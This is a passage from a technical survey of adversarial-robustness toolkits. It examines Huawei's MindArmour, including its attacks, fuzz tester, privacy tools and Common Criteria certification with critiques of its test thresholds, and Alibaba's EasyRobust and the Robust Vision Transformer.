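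PGD's default perturbation budget is 0.3 of the range of pixel values. Researchers often use 0.3 for handwritten digits, but it is almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. A user who tests color photographs with the default will get results that are not comparable with published scores.

The black-box attacks include a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered images, favors those that come closest to fooling the model, and combines and randomly changes them to make the next generation. By default, the population is six, no pixel may change by more than 0.15, and the search stops after 1,000 rounds. HopSkipJump needs only the model's final label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it toward the original while keeping it misclassified. Some attacks, including DeepFool and the genetic algorithm, also work on object detectors. For detectors,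 the user sets the share of objects that may remain detectable, which is 30% by default.

Some MindArmour releases had bugs in their attacks. Version 1.2.1 fixed bugs in PGD and JSMA, and MindSpore's *MindArmour 1.9.1 Release Notes* report a later fix to HopSkipJump. The release notes don't describe the bugs, so PGD tests run on versions before 1.2.1 are worth repeating.

The module's second part flags suspected adversarial examples so that the user can filter them out. The third, defense, relies on adversarial training. The fourth measures the results, and in version 0.1 it had six metrics for attacks and nine for defenses. These included how often the model errs, how confident it is in the wrong label, and how far the altered image is from the original.

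### From attack to retrained model

In MindSpore's *使用NAD算法提升模型安全性* ("Using the NAD algorithm to improve model security"), the developers attack and then retrain LeNet, a small network, on MNIST digits. NAD stands for Natural Adversarial Defense, which despite its name is adversarial training with FGSM. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train LeNet on the MNIST training images, enlarged from 28 by 28 to 32 by 32 pixels.
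2. Measure its accuracy on the test images.
3. Alter the test images using FGSM with a budget of 0.3, and measure accuracy again.
4. Retrain the network for ten passes on a mixture of clean and altered images.
5. Measure the retrained network's accuracy on the clean images and on the altered images from step 3.

| Measurement | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 98.96% | 97.43% |
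| Accuracy on FGSM images | 5.21% | 85.64% |
| Average confidence in the wrong label when the attack succeeds | 0.803 | 0.617 |
| Average confidence in the true label when the attack succeeds | 0.042 | 0.177 |

The network loses 1.5 points on clean images and gains 80 points on attacked ones, but the code for step 4 retrains it on the test images, not the training images. The developers therefore score the network on digits whose correct labels were used to retrain it.

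The second problem is that the developers never attack the retrained network. In step 5, they test it on images that FGSM altered using the old network's gradients, whereas an attacker with access to the retrained network would use that network's gradients. The 85.64% is therefore closer to the result of a transferred attack, which can make a model look much safer than it is. Training on FGSM examples may also have left the network vulnerable to PGD, as it did in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. A fair version of the tutorial would retrain on the training images, then run PGD with many steps against the new network on unseen test images.

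The two columns probably come from different runs. The accuracies before retraining, 0.989583 and 0.052083, equal 95/96 and 5/96 to six decimal places, which suggests a test on 96 images. Those after retraining match 9,727 and 8,550 correct answers out of 9,984, the number of test images that fill complete batches of 32. The larger set could also produce the first two fractions, but that would be an unlikely coincidence. With 96 images, the true accuracy under attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 12%, so six decimal places overstate the test's precision. FGSM clearly broke the original network anywhere in that range.

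The developers' own measurement casts doubt on their claim that the altered digits look almost the same as the originals. Structural similarity, a measure on which identical images score 1, averaged only 0.33. A change of 0.3 amounts to about 76 of the 255 brightness steps, which is easy to see on a black background.

The printed distances are also easy to misread. The L0 distance is 1.70 and the L2 distance 0.47, but changing one or two pixels by at most 0.3 each could not produce an L2 distance that large. Both figures make sense only if the software divides each distance by the corresponding norm of the original image. An L0 distance of 1.70 would then mean that the attack changed 1.7 times as many pixels as were non-black in the original digit. A tester who compared these numbers with L0 or L2 distances from another library would badly underestimate the change.

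### How the fuzz tester works

Fuzzing is an old method of testing ordinary software by feeding it many randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Many fuzzers also record which lines of code each input runs, and keep the inputs that reach new lines as starting points for further changes. This tracking doesn't carry over directly to a neural network, which usually runs the same code for every image. MindArmour therefore measures neuron coverage, or how much of the output range of the network's neurons a set of inputs has reached.

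MindSpore's *AI Model Security Testing Design* credits the idea to two research systems, DeepXplore (2017) and DeepGauge (2018), and describes this loop:

1. The fuzzer picks an image, called a seed, from a queue.
2. It picks a kind of change at random and makes several variants of the seed.
3. The model classifies the variants. Those that still show the same thing as the seed join the set of test results.
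4. If the model classifies a variant correctly, the fuzzer measures neuron coverage.
5. If the variant has raised coverage, it joins the queue as a new seed.

The fuzzer can make 18 kinds of change. Fifteen test natural robustness: six geometric changes such as rotation, three kinds of blur, two changes of lighting or contrast and four kinds of noise. The other three are attacks: FGSM, PGD and the iterative attack that randomly transforms the image. Since changes accumulate when a variant becomes a seed, the fuzzer can also find failures caused by a combination of changes, such as slight rotation and noise.

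The user chooses among five coverage metrics. The one in the official example is k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC). The software first runs the training images through the model and records the lowest and highest output of each neuron. It divides each neuron's range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the test images reach. In symbols,

KMNC(T) = Σₙ (number of sections of neuron n that images in T reach) / (k × N),

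where T is the set of test images, N is the number of neurons and the sum runs over all of them.

In an invented network with two neurons and k = 5, neuron A's output ranges from 0 to 10 on the training images, and neuron B's ranges from 0 to 5. A's five sections are therefore each 2 wide and B's five are each 1 wide, making ten sections in all.

| Image | Output of A | Output of B | New sections | KMNC so far |
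|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 1.0 | 0.5 | One each for A and B | 20% |
| Second seed | 7.0 | 2.5 | One each for A and B | 40% |
| First seed, blurred | 3.0 | 0.8 | One for A | 50% |
| Second seed, with noise | 7.5 | 2.2 | None | 50% |
| Second seed, brightened | 11.0 | 2.9 | None | 50% |

If the model classifies the blurred image correctly, that image joins the queue, because it moved neuron A's output into a new section. The noisy image doesn't join the queue. The brightened image moved A's output beyond its training range, which KMNC doesn't count but two other metrics do. Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs below or above the training range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above it. Of the remaining two metrics, basic neuron coverage counts the neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one image, and top-k neuron coverage counts those that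 rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one image.

### What the printed fuzzing results mean

MindSpore's *Testing Model Security Using Fuzz Testing* runs the fuzzer on LeNet with 100 MNIST test images as seeds and 100 sections per neuron. The seeds alone give a k-multisection neuron coverage (KMNC) of 31.5%, which rises to 43.8% after ten rounds of 20 variants each. The model labels 44.5% of the variants correctly, and the attacks among them succeed 37.5% of the time.

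The rise in coverage doesn't show that the guidance works. KMNC can only stay the same or go up as images accumulate, so 200 variants made at random would probably have raised it too. A useful comparison would have a guided and an unguided fuzzer generate the same number of variants and count the distinct errors each one finds.

The 44.5% is also hard to interpret because it mixes natural changes with attacks. The model misclassified 55.5% of all variants but only 37.5% of those made by attacks, so natural changes must have caused errors more than 55.5% of the time. The settings help to explain this gap. They allow rotations of 90 degrees, after which a person might also misread some digits, and MindSpore gives no rule for deciding whether a variant still shows the same thing as its seed. PGD, by contrast, sometimes takes a single step of 0.05, and even its strongest setting, three steps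 of 0.1, moves a pixel by at most 0.3, although the nominal budget can be 0.4.

The results are most useful as a list of failures to inspect. MindArmour returns each variant with its true label, the model's answer and the kind of change that produced it, so a developer can see whether a change such as motion blur causes most of the errors. Because the seeds, changes and settings are random, two runs give different percentages, so testers comparing two models should give both the same saved variants.

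### Does higher coverage mean a better test?

Coverage-guided testing is based on the assumption that a set of images tests a network better if it exercises more of the network. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) checked this across 100 networks and 25 metrics in *There Is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They found little relation between coverage and robustness, and improving coverage did not help make a network more robust.

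Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) went further in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified existing attacks to raise basic neuron coverage while searching for errors. The test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer errors, contained less natural-looking images and skewed the model's predictions toward particular classes. They tested only the simplest of MindArmour's five metrics, so their results alone are not enough to reject KMNC, but the first study covered a wider range of criteria.

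A plausible reason for these results is that neuron coverage measures which sections of each neuron's output range have been reached, regardless of whether the model's final answer is right. An adversarial example can cross the boundary between two classes while most neurons stay in sections that earlier images have already reached. Random noise may reach many new sections without showing how the model handles real photographs.

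Defenders of coverage testing have two main replies. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) accept that the existing criteria are poor measures of a test set's quality, but blame this on counting neurons one at a time. They instead measure how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed. They report that this measure closely tracks the diversity of the test images and helps find errors. MindArmour's five metrics don't include this measure.

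The other reply is that a fuzzer can be useful even if coverage is unrelated to robustness. Each misclassified variant that a person would still label correctly is a real failure, and developers can rerun the same variants after retraining to see whether the model has become worse. This is a good argument for running the fuzzer, but not for using the coverage figure as a pass mark, because a model with 80% coverage may be no safer than one with 40%.

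### Privacy and model protection

A membership inference test checks whether someone can tell from a model's answers that a particular record was in its training data. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on, so an attacker who can query a hospital's model might learn that a certain patient's scan was among its training images. The tester runs the inference on records whose status is known. If the inference is no more accurate than guessing, this test has found no leak.

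MindArmour's defense is training with differential privacy. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outcomes,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε is the privacy budget, which is unrelated to the perturbation budget of an attack. A small ε and δ mean that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the trained model, so the model can reveal little about that person. The training program limits how much any one example can influence an update and adds random noise, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. MindSpore's *MindArmour* lists private versions of three common optimizers (SGD, Momentum and Adam), all using Gaussian noise, and two methods for tracking how much of the privacy budget training has used.

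The documentation also covers two ways to protect a model's file from theft. The first is to encrypt the parameters. The second, obfuscation, changes the network's structure so that a thief cannot recover the original design or weights, while the owner can still run the model with a password or a custom function. In MindSpore's *Dynamic Model Obfuscation*, the owner loads the protected model with an ordinary MindSpore function, so this protection belongs to MindSpore at least as much as to MindArmour. Both methods make a white-box attack harder, but they don't stop an attacker from querying the running model. The X-Lab team's attacks on commercial image services needed no access to the models' files.

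### Testing a model built in PyTorch

MindArmour runs on Huawei's Ascend processors, graphics processors and ordinary CPUs, so users don't need Huawei hardware. But it does require the MindSpore framework, and version 2.0.0, from 2023, needs MindSpore 1.7.0 or later. MindSpore sets no upper limit, but that doesn't guarantee that MindArmour 2.0.0 works with the framework's 2026 release.

A developer whose model runs in PyTorch can still use the black-box attacks by writing a small wrapper. Its one function receives images as plain arrays, passes them to the PyTorch model and returns the model's predictions. MindSpore must be on the same machine, but it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

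White-box attacks need a network written in MindSpore because they compute gradients through it. The fuzzer also needs a MindSpore model because it reads the outputs of individual neurons, and differentially private training replaces MindSpore's own optimizer. To use any of these on a model from another framework, a developer must rebuild the network in MindSpore and copy over the weights. The project publishes a table matching PyTorch functions to their MindSpore equivalents, which helps with the rebuilding.

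Test results from the rebuilt network apply to the original only if both compute the same thing. Small differences in how the two frameworks pad an image or normalize a layer can change the outputs. A careful tester would first run the same few thousand images through both versions and compare the logits, then try the adversarial examples found on the MindSpore version against the PyTorch model. Any that still work are failures of the original, but the original may also have weaknesses that the converted version doesn't share.

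Recent versions of MindSpore can exchange arrays with PyTorch without copying them, which makes it faster to pass images and predictions between the two. This alone doesn't make white-box attacks possible, because an array doesn't include the record of calculations needed to compute a gradient. For most PyTorch users, a library that supports PyTorch directly, such as IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, takes less work and leaves less room for error. MindArmour makes the most sense for a team that already trains or runs its models in MindSpore, which Huawei designed to work closely with its Ascend chips.

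## The Common Criteria evaluation of MindSpore and MindArmour

Common Criteria is an international scheme in which independent laboratories check whether security products meet written requirements. Huawei submitted MindSpore 1.2 together with MindArmour 1.2.1, and a Dutch certification body approved them in April 2022. The MindSpore project announced this as the first Common Criteria certificate for an AI framework. Huawei also published its test settings, results and pass marks, so outsiders can judge how demanding the tests were.

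### How an evaluation works

The developer first writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should counter and the requirements it must meet. A licensed laboratory tests the product against that document, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. For some kinds of product, such as smart cards, developers can follow a protection profile, a set of requirements for all products of that kind. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.2 Security Target* (2022) doesn't claim to follow one. Huawei therefore chose which properties the laboratory would test and what counted as a pass, although the MindSpore project reports that it worked out the security objectives with the laboratory.

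This freedom can make a certificate worth very little. ISO and IEC, which publish the standard, warn in a draft of its first part that unsuitable methods or irrelevant security properties can lead to "meaningless evaluation results".

Each certificate carries an evaluation assurance level (EAL) from 1 to 7. A higher level means the laboratory examined more evidence, not that the product offers stronger protection. Common Criteria (2004) labels EAL2 "structurally tested" and EAL4 "methodically designed, tested, and reviewed". At EAL2, the laboratory reads a specification of the security functions and an outline of the design, and checks the user guidance and delivery procedures. It repeats some of the developer's tests, adds its own, and looks for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills could exploit. At EAL4, the laboratory also examines a more detailed design and source code, and checks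 how the developer protects its development sites.

Huawei claimed EAL2 with an addition called ALC_FLR.2, which requires the developer to have procedures for accepting users' reports of security flaws, tracking the flaws and distributing corrections. The addition covers how Huawei maintains the product, not how well MindArmour's attacks work.

### Two certificates

*Certification Report MindSpore 1.2* (Brown, Slegers and Ton, 2022) names SGS Brightsight, a commercial laboratory in Delft, as the evaluator. TÜV Rheinland Nederland, which then ran the Dutch scheme's certification body in cooperation with the interior ministry, issued the certificate to Huawei on April 4, 2022. The certificate runs until April 4, 2027, and carries a disclaimer that it is not an endorsement of the product. sec-certs, an online index of security certificates, still listed it as active in August 2026 (*Huawei MindSpore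 1.2*).

The same index includes a second security target, from a later evaluation. Huawei's *MindSpore 1.9 Security Target* (2024) covers MindArmour 1.9.1 and claims EAL4. Brown (2024), in *Certification Report MindSpore v1.9*, reports that the same laboratory tested this version and that it passed. sec-certs' *Huawei MindSpore 1.9* listed the certificate as active in September 2026.

| | MindSpore 1.2 | MindSpore 1.9 |
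|---|---|---|
| MindArmour version | 1.2.1 | 1.9.1 |
| Level | EAL2 with ALC_FLR.2 | EAL4 with ALC_FLR.2 |
| Certification body | TÜV Rheinland Nederland | TrustCB |
| Laboratory | SGS Brightsight | SGS Brightsight |
| Issued | April 4, 2022 | April 15, 2024 |
| Expires | April 4, 2027 | April 15, 2029 |

Members of the Common Criteria recognition agreement accept one another's certificates up to EAL2 with flaw reporting, the level Huawei first chose. Huawei says the agreement has 31 member countries, 17 of which can issue certificates. Only a separate European agreement extends recognition to EAL4.

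Each certificate applies to one version of the software. Both certified versions were out of date when the certificates were issued, since Huawei had released MindSpore 1.6 in January 2022 and 2.0 in June 2023. The framework's 2026 release is not certified. Huawei's first security target lists a digital fingerprint for each installation file, so users of the old version can check that they have the evaluated copy.

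The second certificate is at a higher level, but Huawei tested robustness with the same attacks, networks and pass rules as before. All the white-box and defense results are identical to those for version 1.2 to four decimal places, and only three black-box results differ. Retraining a network normally gives a slightly different accuracy each time, so Huawei most likely carried the old figures over. The document's change history supports this, because the only update to test results it records, in November 2023, concerned the black-box attacks.

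### The requirements that Huawei wrote

The Common Criteria standard has a catalogue of security requirements, but the version Huawei used has none for adversarial examples. Huawei therefore wrote a new class, FAI (for artificial intelligence), as the standard allows. It has two families, each with a single requirement:

- FAI_DLA.1, in the attack family, requires the product to carry out a named attack on named kinds of network, given a stated amount of knowledge about the model, and to lower the model's accuracy by a stated measure.
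- FAI_DLD.1, in the defense family, requires the product to apply a named defense to named kinds of network and to keep accuracy at a stated level.

The developer fills in the attacks, networks and measures, so another company could use the same class with AutoAttack and much stricter thresholds. Huawei filled in the attack requirement twice. The white-box version assumes the attacker knows the model's parameters and roughly knows its loss function, and the black-box version assumes the attacker can obtain the model's logits. Huawei also mentions model theft and training data leaks as possible goals of an attacker, but wrote no requirement for either.

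Huawei listed five white-box and six black-box attacks, although MindArmour had 13 white-box attacks in its first version. The certificate's requirements cover these attacks and two kinds of adversarial training, all for image classifiers. They don't cover the fuzz tester or the privacy tools. Ordinary training and use of models in MindSpore are also outside the scope, so the certificate mainly covers MindArmour, even though it carries MindSpore's name.

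### The pass rule for attacks

Huawei ran each attack and recorded x, the share of attacked images that the network still classified correctly. The threshold for later runs is

T = x + 0.2 · (1 − x),

and an attack passes if a new run under the same conditions leaves the accuracy below T. With a perturbation budget of 0.2, FGSM lowered LeNet5's accuracy on MNIST digits from 0.9873 to 0.3766. The threshold is therefore 0.3766 + 0.2 × 0.6234 = 0.5013. Rearranging the formula gives 1 − T = 0.8 · (1 − x), so a new run has to produce more than 80% as many errors as Huawei's own run did.

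The table gives the results for the seven attacks that Huawei ran on both LeNet5 and the larger ResNet50. The perturbation budget for FGSM and PGD was 0.2 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and PGD took five steps.

| Attack | LeNet5 on MNIST: accuracy | Threshold | ResNet50 on CIFAR-10: accuracy | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.73% | | 94.93% | |
| FGSM | 37.66% | 50.13% | 15.98% | 32.78% |
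| PGD | 11.52% | 29.21% | 0.00% | 20.00% |
| DeepFool | 30.81% | 44.65% | 20.47% | 36.38% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.00% | 20.00% | 64.38% | 71.50% |
| Particle swarm | 8.95% | 27.16% | 23.75% | 39.00% |
| Pointwise | 7.28% | 25.83% | 8.13% | 26.50% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 3.18% | 22.54% | 9.62% | 27.69% |

The last three are black-box attacks. Particle swarm moves a group of altered images toward the most successful one, and pointwise starts from a noisy image that the model gets wrong and restores as many original pixels as it can. Huawei ran four more attacks, including JSMA and HopSkipJump, on LeNet5 alone. These left the model with between 10.68% and 14.50% accuracy.

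The rule tests whether an attack works about as well as it did for Huawei, so a weak attack gets a lenient threshold. If an attack had lowered ResNet50's accuracy only from 94.93% to 94%, the threshold would be 95.2%, and software that returned every image unchanged would pass. None of Huawei's results is that extreme, but the rule does not exclude such a case.

The rule also doesn't account for how much an attack changes the image, although Huawei describes the attacks as making slight changes that a person can see past. Huawei states a perturbation budget for only three of the 11 attacks: FGSM, PGD and one that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. A program that turned every image black would reduce the model's accuracy to about 10%, because each data set has ten classes. No threshold can be lower than 20%, so that program would pass the accuracy test for each of the other eight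 attacks.

### The Carlini-Wagner result

The Carlini-Wagner attack left an undefended ResNet50 with 64.38% accuracy. Accuracy should have fallen close to zero, as it did on LeNet5, because the attack has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation and can keep enlarging it until the model's prediction changes.

PGD reduced ResNet50's accuracy to 0.00%, finding an adversarial example within 8/255 for essentially every image, so the network was not robust. The Carlini-Wagner attack could have found the same examples but missed them about two thirds of the time. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, since PGD succeeded by following the network's gradients.

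The fault therefore lies in the settings or the code. The only setting Huawei gives is a learning rate of 0.005, which controls the size of the optimization steps. If the other settings were MindArmour's defaults, the attack ran one fortieth as many steps as Carlini and Wagner allowed when comparing versions of the attack. That may have been enough for LeNet5 but too few for ResNet50. DeepFool probably has a milder form of the same problem. It also has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, yet 20.47% of the images survived the attack on ResNet50 and 30.81% on LeNet5.

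These Carlini-Wagner settings would mislead a tester because they make the undefended network appear to have 64% robust accuracy, while the same kind of network scores only 43.55% under PGD even after adversarial training. The evaluation uses this weak attack result as its reference, so a future version of MindArmour could pass while leaving 71% of the images correctly classified.

### The retrained networks

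Huawei tested defenses by adversarially training each network for five passes through the data, once with FGSM examples and once with PGD examples, and then measuring its accuracy on clean and attacked images. A new run has to exceed 80% of each accuracy figure.

| Network | Attack used in training and testing | Clean accuracy after training | Threshold | Accuracy under attack, before and after | Threshold |
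|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | FGSM | 98.35% | 78.68% | 37.66% → 93.51% | 74.81% |
| LeNet5 | PGD | 97.86% | 78.29% | 11.52% → 93.93% | 75.14% |
| ResNet50 | FGSM | 85.62% | 68.45% | 15.98% → 60.41% | 48.33% |
| ResNet50 | PGD | 83.49% | 66.79% | 0.00% → 43.55% | 34.84% |

PGD training raised ResNet50's accuracy under attack from zero to 43.55% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 11.4 points. The figures are believable and somewhat below those for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network.

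Huawei doesn't say whether it generated new images to attack the retrained networks or reused images that had fooled the old ones, which is what the developers did in their LeNet tutorial. The ResNet50 results suggest that it generated new ones. Images crafted against an ordinary network barely lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' defended network, so if Huawei had reused old images, its PGD-trained network would probably have scored far above 43.55%.

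The evaluation's main weakness is that it tested each network only against the attack used to train it. Huawei reports no PGD result for the network trained with FGSM. Such training can leave a model vulnerable to PGD, so the network's robust accuracy could be much lower than the reported 60.41%. Five PGD steps are also a weak test of the PGD-trained network, whose accuracy would probably fall below 43.55% under AutoAttack.

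The thresholds are low as well. A repeat of the PGD training on ResNet50 would pass with 67% accuracy on clean images and 35% under attack. Few users would accept a classifier that misclassifies a third of clean images when the undefended version misclassifies 5%.

### What the laboratory added

Brown and colleagues report that SGS Brightsight repeated all of Huawei's tests and tried MindArmour's adversarial examples on other models. The laboratory then attacked networks that MindArmour had protected, using adversarial examples from other AI frameworks. The evaluation took six weeks, and the laboratory found no exploitable vulnerabilities.

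By this last finding, the laboratory presumably meant only that the protected models performed as the security target promised. An attacker could certainly exploit the PGD-trained ResNet50, which misclassified 56% of attacked images by Huawei's own figures. The examples from other frameworks may also have been a weaker test than PGD with the protected model's own gradients, since the laboratory may have crafted them on separate models and transferred them.

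The detailed evaluation report could settle this, but it is confidential. The public report names neither the frameworks nor the budgets and gives no accuracy for any of the laboratory's own tests. Brown describes the second evaluation in almost the same words, again reporting six weeks of testing and no exploitable vulnerabilities. The main difference in the public account is that the second evaluation also drew on audits of the sites where Huawei develops the software.

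### The case for a reproducible baseline

The evaluation helps users spot programming mistakes in an attack because Huawei, unlike Baidu, gives them reference results. For example, anyone can train LeNet5 and run MindArmour's FGSM with a budget of 0.2. If accuracy stays well above 38%, the attack code may contain a mistake.

Preparing the tests may also have led Huawei to find bugs, though it doesn't say how it found them. Both evaluations used an initial release of MindSpore (1.2.0 and 1.9.0) with a later patch of MindArmour (1.2.1 and 1.9.1). The first patch fixed PGD and JSMA, and the second fixed HopSkipJump. All three attacks were on Huawei's list for evaluation. HopSkipJump's result, among others, also changed between the two targets, with accuracy under attack falling from 12.13% to 11.25%.

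With a tolerance of 20%, the tests can still miss serious mistakes. Suppose a bug made PGD no stronger than one-step FGSM. On ResNet50, PGD would then leave 15.98% accuracy, as FGSM did, and pass because this is below the 20% threshold. The LeNet5 test would catch the bug, since FGSM left 37.66% accuracy on that network, above the PGD threshold of 29.21%. Testing on two networks therefore helps, but a tolerance of a few percentage points would catch more mistakes.

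Zhang Kaifan, the laboratory's chief operating officer in Asia, told the MindSpore project that the evaluation had shown certification of AI frameworks to be possible. That claim is fair, since no AI framework had a Common Criteria certificate before this evaluation. The FAI class gives later developers a template they can reuse, and its two requirements would work just as well with stronger attacks and tighter limits. Huawei could have tightened the requirements for the second evaluation but left them unchanged.

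### Why the certificate doesn't qualify a model

The certificate covers MindArmour 1.2.1 but not the models developers harden with it, such as a ship classifier. Huawei states that the evaluation concerns attacks and hardening in general, "not the individual models themselves". The evaluation used LeNet5 and ResNet50 only as test models, on handwritten digits and small photographs in ten classes.

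The security target also makes the developer responsible for choosing suitable MindArmour functions, using trustworthy training data and checking the format of incoming images. Brown and colleagues advise customers to consider the certificate as part of their own risk management and to decide when changes in attack methods call for a new assessment. A buyer would still have to test the finished model on images from its intended use and set a pass mark.

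Huawei's text-recognition service is a better example of testing for a particular use. In 2021, Germany's federal cybersecurity office published AIC4, a set of criteria for AI cloud services. Huawei's engineers used MindArmour to test text-recognition models, and the MindSpore project reports that a model that locates text in images had 66% accuracy under noise, PGD and particle swarm attacks. The engineers then added training on altered images and a detector that identifies adversarial examples with over 95% accuracy. The service passed the AIC4 evaluation that December.

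This test covered a named service and used outside criteria, so it is much closer to model qualification than the Common Criteria certificates are. But the project doesn't report the text-locating model's accuracy under attack after the improvements, how often the detector rejects ordinary images, or what robustness score, if any, the service needed to pass. It also reports no test against an attacker who knows about the detector and tries to fool both it and the recognition model.

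## Alibaba's EasyRobust

EasyRobust is a PyTorch toolkit for training image models to withstand attacks, image corruption and changes in visual style, and for measuring how well they do so. Security researchers at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing company, released it as open source in 2022. AdvBox and MindArmour are built around attacks, whereas EasyRobust takes its main attack code from other projects and contributes training methods, more than 30 trained models and two leaderboards.

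### Release and present state

EasyRobust looks dormant, though Alibaba has not archived it. According to Ecosyste.ms, the repository dates from February 22, 2022, and its code last changed on June 30, 2024. It has 332 stars, less than a quarter of AdvBox's total. Version 0.2.0 came out in September 2022 with 16 adversarially trained models and worked examples of 13 training methods, according to Alibaba's *EasyRobust* package page. The copy of the project page on GitLink, a Chinese code-hosting site, has no news after April 2024. The developers published a paper on the toolkit in March 2025, with co-authors at Zhejiang University and Tsinghua University, but by then the code had not changed for almost nine months.

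A user's copy of an early version of EasyRobust, posted on OpenI as *An Easy-to-use Framework for Large-scale Robust Training*, bundles the toolkit with the Robust Vision Transformer, an image classifier that Alibaba designed in 2021. Another early copy gives a download address inside ARES, Tsinghua's robustness library.

Most of the training examples are variations on one basic script, so a user can see which settings a method changes by comparing its example with that script. Alibaba also published the settings and training logs for many of the models it trained itself, which neither Baidu nor Huawei did for a comparable range of models.

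### Two scoreboards

The adversarial scoreboard ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard minimum test for defenses. The non-adversarial scoreboard covers natural robustness, with seven test sets built around ImageNet's classes. The toolkit's sample program runs most of these tests on an ordinary ResNet50:

| Test | Images | Accuracy of ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | Ordinary photographs | 76.1% |
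| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected in the same way | 63.2% |
| ImageNet-C | Photographs with noise, blur, weather or digital damage | 39.2% |
| ImageNet-R | Cartoons, paintings, video-game graphics and other renditions | 36.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 24.1% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Photographs repainted so that shapes remain but textures don't | 7.4% |
| ImageNet-A | Difficult natural photographs | 0.0% |
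| ObjectNet | Everyday objects at odd angles and in unusual places | Optional, not run |
| AutoAttack | Adversarial examples made from validation images | 0.0% |

The 0.0% on ImageNet-A is less alarming than it looks, because the set's creators kept only photographs that a ResNet50 had misclassified.

For ImageNet-C, the scoreboard gives the mean corruption error (mCE) instead of accuracy. The set has 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. For each kind c, the program adds up the model's error rates E over the five strengths s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. It then averages the 15 ratios and multiplies by 100:

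mCE = 100 × average over c of [ Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(c, s) ].

A lower score is better, and a score of 100 means that the model does as badly as AlexNet. The ResNet50 above scores 76.7.

The leading entries on the adversarial scoreboard all come from ordinary adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues. The model file names indicate an L-infinity budget of 4/255, the usual one for ImageNet. Among these entries, Swin-B and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers, and the rest are convolutional networks, an older design.

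| Adversarially trained model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 75.05% | 47.42% |
| ViT-B/16 | 70.64% | 43.04% |
| ResNet101 | 69.51% | 41.04% |
| SEResNet101 | 71.11% | 37.18% |
| ResNet50 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 60.90% | 29.78% |

Alibaba described the Swin-B result as the state of the art when it released the model in September 2022. Almost every AutoAttack figure on the scoreboard is a multiple of 0.02%, which suggests a test on 5,000 images. If so, Swin-B classified 33 more images correctly under attack than the next model, the smaller Swin-S. EasyRobust's ResNet50 scores almost the same as one from Mądry's laboratory (34.9% against 34.96%), so the toolkit's training code reproduces a known result.

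EasyRobust's results on the non-adversarial benchmark are more mixed. Alibaba's version of AdvProp, a method that uses adversarial examples to improve ordinary accuracy, has a mean corruption error (mCE, where lower is better) of 77.64, slightly worse than the ordinary ResNet50. An outside developer's version reaches 70.81. A model's own score is therefore a better basis for choosing it than the method's reputation.

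Some columns also favor models trained by certain methods. Two versions of ResNet50 trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet, one of them Alibaba's, get 59.37% and 57.38% on Stylized-ImageNet, while the best model trained by any other method gets 24.84%. Because both versions were trained on the same kind of images as those in the test, their scores are a poor guide to how they would handle an unfamiliar change.

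### The Robust Vision Transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every patch draw information from the others, and a small feed-forward network then processes each patch separately. In *Towards Robust Vision Transformer*, Mao, Qi and colleagues (2021) changed one part at a time in DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, and measured its accuracy on clean images and under the FGSM attack, which could change each pixel value by at most one brightness step, or 1/255.

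| Version of DeiT-Ti | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.2% | 22.3% |
| No information about each patch's position | 68.3% | 15.8% |
| More layers working at high resolution | 73.4% | 17.0% |
| Attention limited to nearby patches | 69.1% | 21.0% |
| Convolution, which detects edges and corners, to read the patches | 73.6% | 23.2% |
| Lower resolution in the last two layers | 74.8% | 24.3% |
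| Eight parallel attention units per layer | 73.9% | 25.2% |
| Average of all patches as the basis for the final answer | 72.4% | 28.4% |
| Convolution in the feed-forward networks | 73.9% | 31.9% |

The Robust Vision Transformer (RVT) combines the last five changes. Its smallest version, RVT-Ti, reaches 78.4% accuracy on clean images and 34.8% under FGSM. The five separate gains under FGSM total 21.5 points, but the combined model gains only 12.5, so the effects of the changes must overlap considerably, although Mao and colleagues write that they add up.

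They then added two techniques. The first, position-aware attention scaling, changes the attention formula to

softmax( QKᵀ ⊙ (W / √d) ) V.

Q, K and V are matrices that the network computes from the patches, d is the length of each row of Q and K, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The product QKᵀ gives a score for how relevant each patch is to each other patch. An ordinary transformer divides every score by √d. The RVT also learns a weight in W for each pair of positions, and a small weight reduces the influence of a pair that tends to contribute noise. The second technique, patch-wise augmentation, randomly crops, flips or adds noise to individual patches during training, each with a probability of 10%.

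With both techniques, RVT-Ti reaches 79.2% accuracy on clean images and 42.7% under FGSM. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the augmentation. In separate tests, attention scaling raised accuracy under FGSM by at most 0.6 points over the usual position encoding, while augmentation raised it to about 42%.

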